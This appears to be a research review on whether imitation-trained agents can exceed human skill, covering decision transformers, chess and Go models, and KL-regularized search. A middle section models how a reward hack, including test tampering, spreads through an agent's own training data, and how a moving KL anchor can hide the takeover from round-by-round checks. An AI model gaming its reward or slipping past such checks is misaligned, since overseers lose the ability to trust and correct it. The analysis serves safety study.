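With feedback on each step, the agent can find a plan made of ten one-in-a-hundred steps in about 1,000 tries. Without it, the agent needs about as many tries to find a ten-step plan in which each step has a one-in-two chance. Feedback on steps therefore affects which strategies an agent can reach more than distance per step does. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) describes the general pattern in language models. If a model starts by choosing tokens uniformly at random, its chance of a correct answer shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. Checking the answer after every token can reduce the exponential number of attempts this would otherwise require.

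The figure of 170,000 assumes that the agent samples blindly and that the final score is all or nothing. If the score counted how many of the ten steps were right, and the steps did not affect each other, the agent would need only a few dozen attempts, because it could change one step at a time and keep whatever raised the score. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that learning from total scores is often almost as efficient as learning from step-by-step rewards. This holds, roughly, when one body of experience can cover the situations that different strategies lead to. The paper also constructs problems where learning from total scores takes exponentially more episodes.

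Feedback on steps also requires a judge that can recognise a good step. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a program that checks only final answers is reliable but doesn't show which steps helped. Models that score each step give more information, but they can be biased, and an agent can learn to exploit their mistakes. New strategies are likely to be the hardest to judge. A judge trained on human opinions may give a low score to a step that looks like a mistake to every expert, and so steer the search back to familiar plans.

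### Is the best human a ceiling?

An imitator that rarely does anything new might still outperform the people it copies. Marks thought it could not do much better than the best of them. In a footnote to *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Marks allowed for exceptions but expected that on nearly all tasks the agent could not pass a certain level of performance without exploring new strategies.

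One argument for capping the requested score is that the model has no examples to imitate when asked for a score higher than any in its data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective does not constrain the model's response. *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compared targets from 80% of the best recorded score to twice an expert's score, and no single target worked best across the datasets. A program can reduce any higher request to the best score in the data, but this stops the model from extrapolating at all.

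A high target can also make the agent rely on luck. Suppose half the players in the data take a guaranteed 50 points, and the other half gamble, winning 100 points one time in ten and nothing otherwise. Everyone who scored 100 had gambled, so a model given a target of 100 gambles too, and averages 10 points.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) attributes such failures to a mismatch between the definition of success and the designer's real objective. When the two agree, imitating successes improves the policy, but this method can be too cautious. For example, if two equally common moves win 52% and 48% of the time, the better move appears in 52% of the wins, so a model that imitates winners plays it only 52% of the time.

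A perfect imitator of a group takes each action as often as the group does on average. Its expected score is therefore the average of the members' scores, which cannot be higher than the best member's. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) prove this in *Transcendence* for experts who all face the same situations equally often. They then show that a small change to how the program uses the model can raise its score above the best expert's.

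### A chess model that beats its teachers

The change is to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the actions to which the model gives the highest probability. At a temperature of 1, the program samples each action with the probability the model gives it, and near zero it almost always takes the most probable one.

Suppose chess players find the right move in a position 40% of the time, and otherwise make one of six different mistakes, each 10% of the time. An exact imitator also finds the right move 40% of the time. At a sampling temperature near zero, it plays the right move every time, because that move is the most common. In effect, the players vote on the move, and the mistakes split the remaining votes. If the other 60% all made the same mistake, the imitator would play that mistake instead.

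Zhang and colleagues trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess. They limited the data to players rated up to 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500, and gave the models only the moves and results of the games, without the players' ratings or the rules of chess. Each model then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1,000 and up to 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass those players.

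The researchers think this happened because the stronger players' choices were less varied. In positions that came up more than 100 times, variety fell as the rating limit rose. A player rated 1,000 may play like one rated 1,500 who makes random mistakes, but the gap between 1,500 and 2,000 is not just random mistakes, and averaging cannot supply knowledge that all the players lack.

Lowering the temperature helped most in a few positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, it raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than five points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's top move rose from about 23% to 30%.

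This experiment shows that an imitator can outperform everyone it learned from. It is much weaker evidence about superhuman ability, since many people have chess ratings above 1,500. Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors provides no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert. Lowering the temperature also makes rare moves rarer. A brilliant move that one player in 100 would find disappears along with the blunders, so the model becomes stronger but less inventive. The same change should suppress harmful actions that only a few people take, but if most people share a bad habit, the model would show it almost every time.

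### Combining different people's knowledge

An imitator can also surpass the individuals it imitates by pooling what they know. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three ways this can happen and tests each with simulated experts who write about fictional people and places.

Separate mistakes cancelled out here, as they did in chess. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest, a model trained on their writing answered over 80% of questions correctly.

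A model can also learn whom to follow on each subject. This helps when non-experts share a misconception, so that a majority vote would be wrong. It only works if people write more about what they know than about what they don't. In this experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. With enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect.

The hardest task was to combine facts that no single expert knew together. A question might ask where a book's author was born, when one expert knows who wrote the book and another knows where that person was born. A model with a billion parameters was trained on 80,000 examples of such two-step facts, each within one expert's knowledge. On questions that crossed between experts, it scored 34%, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. When it could write out the intermediate fact, it scored over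 60%. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing the fact down makes the problem easier, because the model then needs only one expert's knowledge at a time.

Combining knowledge in this way can produce answers that no contributor could have given, so the ability of the best individual does not always limit what a model can do. The disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture also combined ideas from different fields, although OpenAI's reasoning models learn from rewards as well as from human text. Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills.

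### When prediction is harder than writing

Another argument against a human ceiling is that predicting what people write can take more ability than writing it. *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* argues that a language model's training task is harder than being a human. For example, a textbook writer can multiply two large primes and print the product, followed by the primes. A model that has seen only the product must factor it to predict the primes, which is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, the model has to predict the result of an experiment from its description, whereas the scientists ran the experiment before reporting the result.

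A commenter on the post agreed that this training task does not cap a model at human intelligence, but thought parts of the argument were confused or wrong. One gap is that training on a hard task may not succeed. For example, a model can predict most text well without ever learning to factor large numbers.

A model's greater ability may also not show in its behaviour. If a model can find the best move in a chess position but is predicting a weak player, the accurate prediction is the weak player's mistake. The argument is strongest where the text contains answers that people reached with information or tools the model lacks. It gives less reason to expect strategies that appear nowhere in the text, though reward training might later draw on abilities the model developed to predict people.

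### Copying results without copying the learning

People who discover new strategies usually learn a lot in the process. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026) that a model cannot acquire this kind of learning by copying what learners do. In his main example, a program learns an Atari game by trial and error, adjusting its parameters millions of times. A transformer trains on a record of the whole process and learns to predict the program's moves. Developers then freeze the transformer's parameters.

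Byrnes doubts that the frozen transformer could keep improving as the original program would. It would have to reproduce the effect of millions of parameter changes without changing its own parameters. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could do this, but Byrnes argues that the only practical way to find out what a large learning process will produce is to run it. By the same reasoning, a language model might imitate a person before and after a month of studying mathematics, but not the years of learning that lead to a new field.

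Commenters replied that a language model can write notes to itself and build on them, and that reinforcement learning could teach it to write better ones. Byrnes answered by imagining an experiment, which nobody has run. Developers would train a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then give it a linear algebra textbook to consult. Byrnes predicts that the model could not solve hard new problems in the subject, because each idea depends on others that it never learned.

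Another commenter blamed the transformer's design rather than imitation. A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many learning steps it can carry out in succession. A network with a different kind of memory might not have this limit. Others cited experiments in which models learned from records of another agent's training and then improved at unfamiliar tasks. Byrnes found the experiments unconvincing and suggested a clearer test, which was to cut off the records before the original agent had finished improving and see whether the imitator kept improving past that point.

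Byrnes's argument is plausible for long periods of learning that require many new concepts, but it does not show how many useful discoveries need such learning. It also applies only to imitators whose parameters stay fixed, so it does not apply to Marks's online phase, which changes the agent's parameters.

### Safety as a limit on creative work

Varshney and Varshney (2023), in *A Banal Account of a Safety-Creativity Tradeoff in Generative AI*, describe a more general version of the tension. They define creative work as both good and new, and suggest measuring novelty by the KL divergence between a collection of earlier works and the same collection with the new work added.

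If every design in a collection has equal weight, adding one new design to a collection of 10 changes each old design's share from 1/10 to 1/11, a divergence of ln(11/10), or about 0.1 nats. Adding one to a collection of 1,000 gives only about 0.001 nats. This fits their remark that creativity is easier in young fields, where much is still unexplored.

In earlier mathematical work, Lav Varshney found that when creativity recombines familiar ideas, higher quality means lower novelty on average. This trade-off limits which combinations of quality and novelty are possible. A safety rule excludes some works, which limits the combinations further and makes creativity harder. Varshney and Varshney expect little conflict between safety and creativity in most applications, because tasks that need safety, such as writing standard documents, tend not to need creativity. A poet looking for inspiration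 needs creativity but not much safety. However, some important tasks, such as developing a new medicine, need both.

The account assumes that AI creativity consists of recombination and that the system already makes the best possible use of its options. Varshney and Varshney note that people, by contrast, are often more creative under constraints. This may be because people can search only a small part of what is possible, and a constraint can direct them to a more promising part. The same could be true of an agent that can draw only a limited number of samples.

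The argument also does not establish how much a given safety rule limits creativity, which depends on what the rule excludes. A rule against poisonous mushrooms excludes some of a chef's possible dishes, but the best remaining dish may be just as original. A rule that every dish must resemble what other chefs already cook excludes the most original dishes, including those that are safe to eat.

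## How fast behaviour shifts when an agent learns from its own output

A rule that new work must resemble earlier work loosens over time if the agent's own work counts as earlier work. In Marks's online phase, the agent trains on episodes it recorded itself, so behaviour that was rare at the start can become common. The speed of this shift determines how soon a useful discovery becomes common and how long people have to notice a harmful one.

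### The online decision transformer

The agent that Zheng and colleagues built starts as an ordinary decision transformer trained on recorded play. The program then fills a store with the highest-scoring recorded episodes, about 1,000 of them in most of the experiments, and repeats four steps:

1. The program sets a high target score, and the agent plays one whole episode. It draws each action at random from its policy, because this gives more varied data than always taking the average action.
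2. The new episode enters the store and the oldest one leaves.
3. The program replaces the target score with the score the agent achieved. If the target was 90 points and the agent got 60, the episode becomes an example of how to get 60.
4. The model trains on short excerpts from the store for 300 updates, and the cycle starts again.

As the program stores better episodes, it can aim for a higher score. Marks preferred a target that rises with the stored scores, such as their 95th percentile. Zheng and colleagues tried this on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, but a fixed target of twice an expert's score worked better, so they used that throughout.

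The agent was tested on simulated robots, with data from partly trained computer agents. The scores below are scaled so that an expert policy gets about 100.

| Task | Before the online phase | After 200,000 online steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 67.0 | 97.5 |
| Walker | 72.2 | 76.8 |
| HalfCheetah | 42.7 | 42.2 |
| Ant | 91.3 | 90.8 |
| Ant in a simple maze | 53.1 | 88.5 |

Across eight robot-movement datasets, the online phase added about 50 points in total, compared with about 6 for a leading conventional method, although their final scores were almost equal. None of the data came from people, so the results provide little evidence about improving beyond human level.

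Zheng and colleagues also made an observation relevant to Marks's argument. They found that training on the recorded data until convergence "might hurt the exploration performance", so they stopped much earlier. This is the closest their work comes to directly supporting the idea that a worse fit speeds up improvement. But it is a remark about tuning, and stopping early might help for another reason, such as leaving the network easier to change.

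The online phase also made the Hopper agent much less responsive to its target score. Before this phase, the agent played poorly when given a low target, but afterwards it played at nearly its best even when the target was very low. An operator therefore could not rely on a modest target to restore the agent's earlier behaviour.

### What came after it

Later researchers improved on these results by training more directly on reward. *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (Luo and Zhu, 2026) compared several versions. When the recorded data came from an untrained policy, the original online method averaged 20 points on three tasks. The version from *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024), which added some reinforcement learning, averaged 82. Luo and Zhu's method, which uses only reinforcement learning in the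 online phase, averaged 107. It needed several to tens of times more interaction with the environment but far fewer network updates.

The cited explanation is that the original method learns how actions change with the target score, while improvement depends on how changes in the actions affect the score. Marks had considered training a generative model directly on reward and expected this "would probably ruin" the safety advantages. The stronger successor therefore lacks the feature that interested Marks.

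*OnDeFog* (2026) adapts the original design to agents that miss some of their observations. But *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) found that the original design did poorly when it had to learn entirely online, and that setting the target too high could be catastrophic. Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning* that methods of this family get close to the best possible behaviour when the environment is nearly deterministic. Where chance matters more, a tiny change in the environment can abruptly change how well the agent reaches its goals.

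### Three ways to aim

Suppose the store holds 10,000 episodes, and in one of them the agent hacked its reward and scored far above the rest. How often the retrained agent hacks depends on how the program chooses which scores to aim for. *Safety considerations for online generative modeling* lists three options: a fixed score, a top percentile of past scores, and exponential weighting, which samples from the tilted policy. The table gives the hack's share of the next episodes if the model fits the store exactly. The figure for exponential weighting holds if all the other episodes have the same score and λ is 1.

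| Aim | Hack's share of the next episodes |
|---|---|
| A fixed score that ordinary play reaches and the hack overshoots | 0% |
| A fixed score that only the hack reaches | 100% |
| Any score in the top 5% | 0.2% |
| Exponential weighting, hack scores 5 higher | 1.5% |
| Exponential weighting, hack scores 20 higher | almost 100% |

Marks compared using a fixed score to satisficing, which means looking for a good enough result rather than the best one. A fixed score protects against the hack only if ordinary play reaches that score. Even then, a commenter on Marks's post suggested, a hack could defeat it by letting the agent take control of its score and hold it at the target. If ordinary play gets exactly 100 points one time in 20 and the hack gets exactly 100 every time, hacks are up to 20 times as common among the 100-point episodes as in the whole store.

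The percentile option also depends on how the target is defined. "Any score in the top 5%" includes the hack, while "exactly the 95th-percentile score" excludes it at first. If repeated accidents raised the hack's share above 5%, the 95th-percentile score would become the hack's score, and the agent would switch to hacking every time.

### One lucky hack

Marks expected new behaviour to spread slowly and hesitantly, which would give people time to step in. The same commenter disagreed with Marks and expected it to spread quickly, because a model that has learned how its environment works might need to see a trick only once. Psychologists test whether rodents have this kind of knowledge by moving the food in a T-shaped maze. An animal that has learned a map of the maze goes straight to the new location next time, while one that relies on habit keeps returning to the old one. The commenter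 thought that larger models do more implicit planning and would adapt faster.

Marks answered with an example of 10,000 episodes and a top-5% target. Only one of the 500 episodes in the top 5% is a hack. A model that always hacked would predict the other 499 very badly, so training should raise the hack's probability only slightly.

The commenter replied that one score of 10,000, among scores that usually fall near 100, would completely change the model's estimate of which scores are possible. Its estimate of the 95th percentile would jump, and its behaviour would "flip instantaneously". Marks pointed out that the program calculates the percentile from the stored scores, where one outlier among 10,000 scores makes almost no difference. The model also learns what past episodes with a given score looked like, rather than how to get that score by whatever means work.

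Marks is right about an exact imitator with a top-5% target, but the commenter's prediction fits the target Zheng and colleagues used, which was deliberately out of reach. If a hack reached that target, the store would contain only one example of the requested score, and an exact imitator would copy that example every time.

Arithmetic can't show how a real network generalises from one example. The network might ignore an odd episode, or connect it with other things it has learned and hack more often than the store's contents would suggest. The commenter also noted that an agent with good language skills would not have to find the trick itself, since someone could tell it. Another commenter suggested adding artificial exploits to NetHack, a difficult dungeon game, and measuring how readily an agent finds and uses them.

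### How the hack spreads

After the first round, the hack's share grows quickly. Let s be its share of the store, and let the target be the top fraction q of scores. As long as s is below q, all the hacks fit inside the top fraction, where their share is s/q. If the agent then refills the whole store with new episodes, the hack's share becomes

s′ = s / q

With q = 5%, the share of episodes that are hacks grows 20-fold in each of the first three rounds, from 0.01% to 0.2%, then 4%, then 80%. In the fourth round, every episode in the top 5% is a hack, so the agent always hacks.

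This assumes that the model fits the store exactly, that every hack scores above every ordinary episode, and that the hack appears as often as its average rate predicts. The last assumption is fairly safe here, because 20 of the next 10,000 episodes should be hacks and the probability of getting none is about one in 500 million. Without selection, the hack would not become more common on average, and it would have a 37% chance of disappearing in the first round.

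Marks suggested keeping a fixed proportion of the training data human, for instance half. If a fraction h of the data is always human and people never hack, the calculation becomes

s′ = (1 − h) · s / q

Keeping half the data human therefore cuts the growth factor only from 20 to 10. The table shows how often the agent hacks in each new batch, starting from one hack in a store of 10,000.

| Round | No human data | Half human data |
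|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 2% |
| 3 | 80% | 20% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% |

The agent can still hack every time, even though the human data can never contain a hack, because the target selects the half of the store that holds the agent's own output.

The spread stops only if the growth factor is below 1, so with a top-5% target, more than 95% of the data must be human. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved a similar condition for image generators in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). In their model, a person picks one of K generated images, and the next generator trains on a mixture of picked and original images. Picking can make an image at most K times as common. They proved that the generator stays within a fixed KL divergence of the original data if K times the share of picked images is below 1.

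If people pick one of two images and 40% of the training data are picked images, the growth factor is at most 0.8 and the divergence never exceeds 1.1 nats. The condition is sufficient to limit the divergence but may not be necessary. In one experiment, the proportions of planes, cats and other classes stayed roughly even when a third of the training data were selected generated images and the rest were real. When the generator trained only on its own images, selected for looking like planes, planes dominated its output within ten rounds.

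### Rounds and episodes

Real systems may replace only part of the store at a time. The next table shows how long hacks then take to fill the top 5% of episodes, after which the agent always hacks. The store again starts with one hack in 10,000 episodes, and the target is again the top 5%. Each update removes the oldest episodes first, as in Zheng and colleagues' method, and no human data stay in the store permanently.

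| Episodes replaced each round | Growth per round | Rounds needed | New episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 times | 3 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 times | 6 | 6,000 |
| 100 | 1.2 times | 35 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 1.002 times | about 3,100 | about 3,100 |

For example, when the agent adds 1,000 episodes, each hack among the top 500 produces two more on average, making three in total because the original stays in the store.

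Partial replacement slows the spread of hacks per round but speeds it up per episode, because the agent starts copying each new hack sooner. Small batches therefore give people more chances to intervene if they review the agent once a round, but less time if they can check only a fixed number of episodes a day, since hacks spread over fewer episodes.

Permanent human data may not help much when episodes enter one at a time. The probability that the next episode is a hack equals the hack's share of the top 500, whether or not half the store is human data. In a store of 1,000 that replaces one episode at a time, a single hack would fill the top 5% after about 200 episodes. The 200,000 online steps in Zheng and colleagues' experiments amount to at least 200 episodes.

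These figures also assume that the model fully fits the store after every change, which 300 updates may not achieve. An imperfect fit could delay the hack, or speed it up if the network generalises from the first few examples.

### A fixed anchor and a moving one

A KL penalty can produce the same kind of gradual spread. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that the penalty can anchor the policy to either the original trained model or the policy from just before the update. The penalty sets a lasting limit on how far behaviour can shift only if the anchor is the original model; otherwise it limits only how fast behaviour shifts.

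Suppose training finds the best policy under the penalty in every round, and the reward never changes. Starting from the base policy B, the first round gives the tilted policy

P₁(x) = B(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z₁

If the anchor stays at B, the second round has the same objective and therefore the same best policy. However many rounds follow, the agent stays at P₁. If the anchor moves to P₁ instead, the second round tilts the policy again:

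P₂(x) = P₁(x) · exp(r(x)/λ) / Z = B(x) · exp(2r(x)/λ) / Z₂

After k rounds the exponent is k · r(x)/λ, which equals r(x)/(λ/k). So k rounds with a moving anchor at strength λ give the same policy as one round with a fixed anchor at strength λ/k. Ten rounds weaken the penalty tenfold, and with enough rounds it almost disappears. Ferbach and colleagues derive the same relation for repeated selection when people choose from a very large number of images.

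The next table follows a hack with a base probability of 0.01% and a reward 2 higher than everything else, with λ = 1.

| Round | Hack's probability, fixed anchor | Hack's probability, moving anchor | Distance from base, moving anchor (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.07% | 3.9% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.07% | 23% | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.07% | 69% | 5.7 |
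| 6 | 0.07% | 94% | 8.5 |

With the moving anchor, no single round changes the policy by more than 0.5 nats. A developer who checked only the change since the last round would see nothing unusual while the hack took over.

Even with a fixed anchor, the tilted policy often produces a hack if the hack's reward is high enough, so the developer has to choose λ based on the largest possible reward.

Designers can also combine the two. Luo and Zhu update their anchor once for every four updates of the policy, which slows the shift without ending it. *KL-Regularized Policy Iteration for Adaptive LQR* (2026), a study of automatic control, uses the previous policy as the anchor but first makes its probabilities more even. Without this step, the small random actions that the controller uses to learn about its machine die out. In the single-decision case above, evening out the probabilities would stop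 the policy from becoming ever more extreme. But each round would also weaken the base policy's influence, so the final policy would no longer depend on how people behave.

### What a lasting limit costs

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested how long an agent should stay close to its starting policy. Simulated robots trained on recorded data, then learned online without further access to that data. One comparison, on three tasks, was between keeping a KL penalty towards the starting policy throughout, leaving it out, and reducing it steadily to zero.

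Without the penalty, performance collapsed early in the online phase. A permanent penalty made performance steadier but could lower the final result, especially when the starting policy was not already strong. Reducing the penalty over time most consistently combined early stability with good final results.

A lasting limit can therefore restrict improvement as well as harm, at least for robots that start with mediocre skills. The early collapse also shows that moving quickly away from the starting policy isn't always the fastest way to improve. These experiments measured task success, not reward hacking, so they don't show whether removing the anchor later is safe. By the calculation above, removing it ends the lasting limit, even if the agent behaved well with it in place.

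### Good and harmful discoveries spread alike

In all these calculations, a behaviour's next share depends only on its current share and its measured reward. A useful new tactic and a reward hack that start equally rare and score equally well therefore spread at the same speed. A designer can slow both by selecting less strongly. Changing the target from the top 5% to the top 50% cuts the growth factor from 20 to 2, so a hack or a useful discovery that starts in one of 10,000 episodes takes 14 rounds instead of four to become the agent's only behaviour.

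Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe reinforcement learning in language models as a form of natural selection, in which answers with above-average reward become more common. When a program checks the answers, the outcome depends on

J = share of correct answers that pass − share of wrong answers that pass

If J is positive, correct answers eventually dominate, and the checker's errors mainly slow this down. If J is negative, wrong answers eventually dominate. When Rad and colleagues added artificial errors to the checker for a 3-billion-parameter model learning to write Python, the model's accuracy rose or fell as predicted.

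An average over all wrong answers can hide a single exploit, though. Suppose correct programs pass 90% of the time, ordinary wrong ones pass 10% of the time, and a program that tampers with the tests always passes. With a moving anchor and λ = 1, the ratio of correct programs to ordinary wrong ones grows by a factor of about 2.2 per round. The ratio of the exploit to correct programs grows by a factor of only about 1.1, so an exploit that starts 10,000 times rarer than correct programs needs about 92 rounds to become as common, and training appears to work for most of that time.

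The common training method that Rad and colleagues analyse may allow even more time at the start. In their equations for a perfect checker, a rare correct answer's proportional growth rate depends on the square root of its share, so the rate is about ten times lower at a share of 0.01% than at 1%. The same equations imply that a rare exploit that the checker always rewards would start just as slowly if every other answer failed the check.

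People can use this time to separate good discoveries from bad ones. Marks proposed learning the reward from human feedback during the online phase, so that people could give low ratings to the agent's first attempts at deception before such attempts looked normal. The hack's measured reward would then fall, and selection would make it less common.

The chance of catching hacks early depends on which episodes people review. In the example of 10,000 episodes, 20 of the new episodes are hacks after one round. A reviewer who checks 100 episodes at random has about an 18% chance of seeing one. A reviewer who checks 100 of the 500 highest-scoring episodes at random has a 99% chance, because all the hacks are among those 500. The useful discoveries are there too, so a reviewer can approve them in the same check.

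Finding a hack helps only if the reviewer recognises it as one. A bucket over a robot's camera is easy to spot, but a false proof or a well-hidden lie may look like an unusually good answer. Marks wanted the agent's abilities to grow no faster than the reward model's accuracy about what people value. This would require slowing the agent whenever reviewers could no longer judge its best-scoring work, even if that work was good.

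## Human likeness, strength and safety in games and driving

Reviewers may hold back an agent's best ideas if they slow it down whenever they cannot judge its best work. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, according to Envisioning's *Move 37*, but the move helped AlphaGo win.

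### Moves that people rarely play

Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of such a move at one in 10,000. Envisioning attributes the estimate to AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves for the program to examine. The developers first trained a network to predict expert human moves. They then adjusted it through self-play (games against itself) to win rather than to predict (Silver, 2016). The figure is therefore only a rough guide to the probability that an imitator of experts would give the move.

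An exact imitator with that estimate would play move 37 in one such position out of 10,000, and a quantilizer with q = 1% would play it in at most one out of 100. An agent certain to play it has a KL divergence from the imitator of ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, at that decision.

Lee Sedol won the fourth game against AlphaGo with the help of move 78. Google DeepMind puts the chance of a person playing that move at one in 10,000, the same as for AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game. A person can therefore find a move that is very unlikely under a model of people. A rule against all moves this rare would have blocked both moves.

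In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained a program, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It began with random moves. In each position it used its network to search ahead, and the network then learned to predict which move the search favoured and who won the game. This improved the network, which made the next round of searches stronger. For comparison, the researchers trained a network of the same design on human amateur games and tested both networks on games between professionals.

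| Network | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught, 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught, larger network, 40 days | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player beat the human-trained one within the first 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind (2017) credited this result to self-play from a random start.

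AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself without seeing any human games, was worse at predicting professionals' moves than a network trained on human games, but better at predicting who would win. Its first choice still matched the professional's move about half the time. A larger network trained for longer agreed with professionals more often than the network from the short run. AlphaGo Zero also rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, and later preferred variants that were previously unknown.

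A program trained on human data can still surpass human level. AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero but learned partly from human games, beat top professionals 60–0 online. It then lost 89 games to 11 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days. That match does not isolate the effect of human data, because Master also used hand-designed descriptions of the board.

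Human examples are easy to do without in Go. The rules determine exactly who has won, and a program can try strange moves over millions of games without risk to anyone. A higher score always means better play, so AlphaGo Zero's reward left out nothing that it needed human examples to learn.

### Searching close to a human model

An agent can also search for strong moves with a penalty for departing from human play. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) varies the size of this penalty. Its chess experiments use Maia, a family of networks that imitate Lichess players of a given rating. Maia1900 learned from about 10 million games between players rated 1900 to 1999, but it plays well below their level.

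Jacob and colleagues added a look-ahead search. From the current position, the program explores one line of play after another. At each point in a line it follows the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here Q(a) is the average result so far of the lines through move a, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Maia gives the move probability τ(a), N counts the lines explored from this position, and n(a) counts those that continued with a. The second term is large for moves that people often play but the search has hardly tried. A high c keeps the search close to Maia, while a c near zero makes it rely almost entirely on the estimated results.

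Suppose two moves look equally good, but people play one of them half the time and the other once in 10,000 times. After N lines, the popular move's bonus has shrunk to roughly 0.5c/√N, while the untried move's has grown to 0.0001c · √N, so the search first tries the rare move after about 5,000 lines. Jacob and colleagues allowed 50 lines per turn, so their program would rarely try a move like move 37.

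After the search, the program plays each move in proportion to how often it explored that move. This comes close to the policy π that maximises

Σₐ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(τ‖π)

where λ is about c/7 for a search of 50 lines. Setting the derivative to zero gives

π(a) = λ · τ(a) / (A − Q(a))

with A chosen so that the probabilities add up to one. Take a position with two moves, where people play the better one only 10% of the time and its value is higher by 0.2, or ten percentage points in the chance of winning. The agent plays it about 11% of the time with c = 10, 22% with c = 2 and 69% with c = 0.5.

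The next table shows how the dial affected Maia1900 and a similar imitator of professional Go players. Each win rate is against the same imitator without search.

| Dial c | Chess: human moves predicted | Chess: games won | Go: human moves predicted | Go: games won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
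| 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

Each reduction in c, which weakens the pull towards the imitator, made the agent both stronger and more like the human players until c reached 2. Further reductions made it stronger but less human-like, and at c = 0.5 it predicted people's moves less well than the imitator alone.

An agent can therefore become more like people by moving away from the model that imitates them. With c = 2, the agent moved away from Maia1900 but closer to the players Maia1900 copies. In a smoothed version of the same search, the average prediction loss fell from 1.440 to 1.418. Since this loss equals the KL divergence plus a constant, KL(players‖agent) fell by about 0.02 nats, which means the search corrected part of Maia1900's error in fitting the players.

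Search probably improves the predictions because people look ahead before they move and Maia does not. For 1900-rated players, it raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and by 2.2 points in games that allow 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. For 1100-rated players, accuracy rose only from 51.1% to 51.3%. Jacob and colleagues did not test the agents against people, so the win rates show only that search made them much stronger than a fairly weak imitator.

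### Diplomacy

Chess and Go have one winner and one loser. Diplomacy is a seven-player game of conquest in which players need each other's help and everyone moves at once. In the version Jacob and colleagues used, players cannot send messages, so they have to guess what the others intend.

Their program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from an imitator and estimates the outcomes with a second network trained on human games. It then calculates strategies for all seven players, with a penalty of λ · KL(π‖τ) on each player's strategy π for departing from the imitator's policy τ. Each strategy gradually approaches the tilted policy, where the reward for an action is its average payoff against the other players.

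With a penalty weight of λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human moves about as well as the imitator and scored 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty and predicted human moves about 6% better. Two earlier agents that relied on reinforcement learning predicted only 29.1% and 37.8% of human orders.

The gain at λ = 0.001 is surprising because the penalty is so weak. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and if one action is worth 0.01 more than another, the difference multiplies its relative weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Human habits therefore affect only choices between actions of almost equal value. The result suggests that many such choices arise, and that choosing as people do does not lower the payoff and may raise it. The evidence that it raises the payoff is fairly weak. In games with a mixed pool of agents, the penalised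 agent averaged 32.9% of the points and the best unpenalised agent 31.3%, each with a standard error of 0.7 percentage points.

Predicting ordinary moves accurately also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid rare disasters. Jacob and colleagues prove that the agent's KL divergence from the imitator eventually falls to at most the range of possible payoffs divided by λ. With a payoff range of 1 and λ = 0.1, this limit is 10 nats, which would allow an action that the imitator takes one time in a million to become 76% likely.

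### The price of a rare strategy

A short argument limits how much payoff an agent can lose by staying close to people. Suppose that an action a would earn u(a). The agent could always choose it, for a charge of λ · ln(1/τ(a)). The best policy under the penalty must do at least as well as this option after charges, so

payoff ≥ u(a) − λ · ln(1/τ(a))

Jacob and colleagues prove a similar limit for two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

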